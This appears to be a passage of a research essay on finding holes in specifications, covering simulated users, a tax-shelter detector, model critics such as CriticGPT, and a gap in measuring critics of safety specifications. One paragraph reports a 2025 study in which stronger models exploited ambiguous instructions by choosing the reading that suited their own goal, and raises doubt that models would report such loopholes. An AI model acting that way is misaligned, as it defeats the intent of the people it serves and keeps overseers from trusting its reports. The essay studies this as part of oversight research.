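Product designers have used simulated users to look for needs that people don't mention. Elicitron, a system that Ataei and colleagues described in 2024, creates a varied set of simulated users, has each one act out using a product, and then interviews them. In one experiment, this produced more unstated needs than conventional interviews with people, though real users might not recognise all of those needs as their own. Still, the method gives each persona a task, and the inspection experiments suggested that tasks help readers more than roles do.

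Tax shelters are a closer equivalent to a hole in a specification, since they can comply with a statute's wording while defeating its purpose. In 2022 Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme proposed Shelter Check, an AI system that would search for such strategies so that the government could block them before taxpayers used them. Their proposal gives no count of real shelters found by a model.

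In 2025, Choi and colleagues tested whether models exploit loopholes in instructions. They gave each model a goal and an ambiguous user request that conflicted with it. Several of the stronger models identified the ambiguity and chose the reading that suited the goal. The researchers had written the ambiguities themselves, so nobody had to judge whether the loopholes were real. The results give some reason to think models can recognise loopholes, but less reason to expect them to report one they have a reason to use.

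### Trained critics of summaries and code

In 2022, before most of this work, OpenAI researchers trained models to criticise summaries. People who read the critiques found about 50 per cent more flaws than people who worked without them, with human evaluators deciding what counted as a flaw. The researchers also found that models could sometimes identify a poor answer without stating what was wrong with it. This is a reason to ask a simulated critic for a score as well as an explanation, since the score may reflect a problem the explanation leaves out.

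In 2024 OpenAI trained CriticGPT to review code that ChatGPT had written. For part of the test, contractors inserted bugs and recorded them, so the researchers knew which ones to look for. The critic caught more of these bugs than paid human reviewers did, but it also reported bugs that did not exist. People working with the critic caught about as many bugs as it did alone and reported fewer invented ones. Having people work with a model critic could also filter out invented objections to a specification.

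### The missing measurement

No published study appears to have measured what share of the known holes in a formal safety specification a critic finds when the affected people decide which outcomes are holes. The nearest figures are the 74 per cent from programming contests and the 88 to 94 per cent from the two-step method in Lean and Dafny. In both cases the critic had a full written statement of what the author wanted, so it did not have to work out objections that nobody had written down.

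The heating rule would pass that kind of review. Nobody yet knows how often a critic would notice that the rule lets a controller leave a resident asleep in an armchair.
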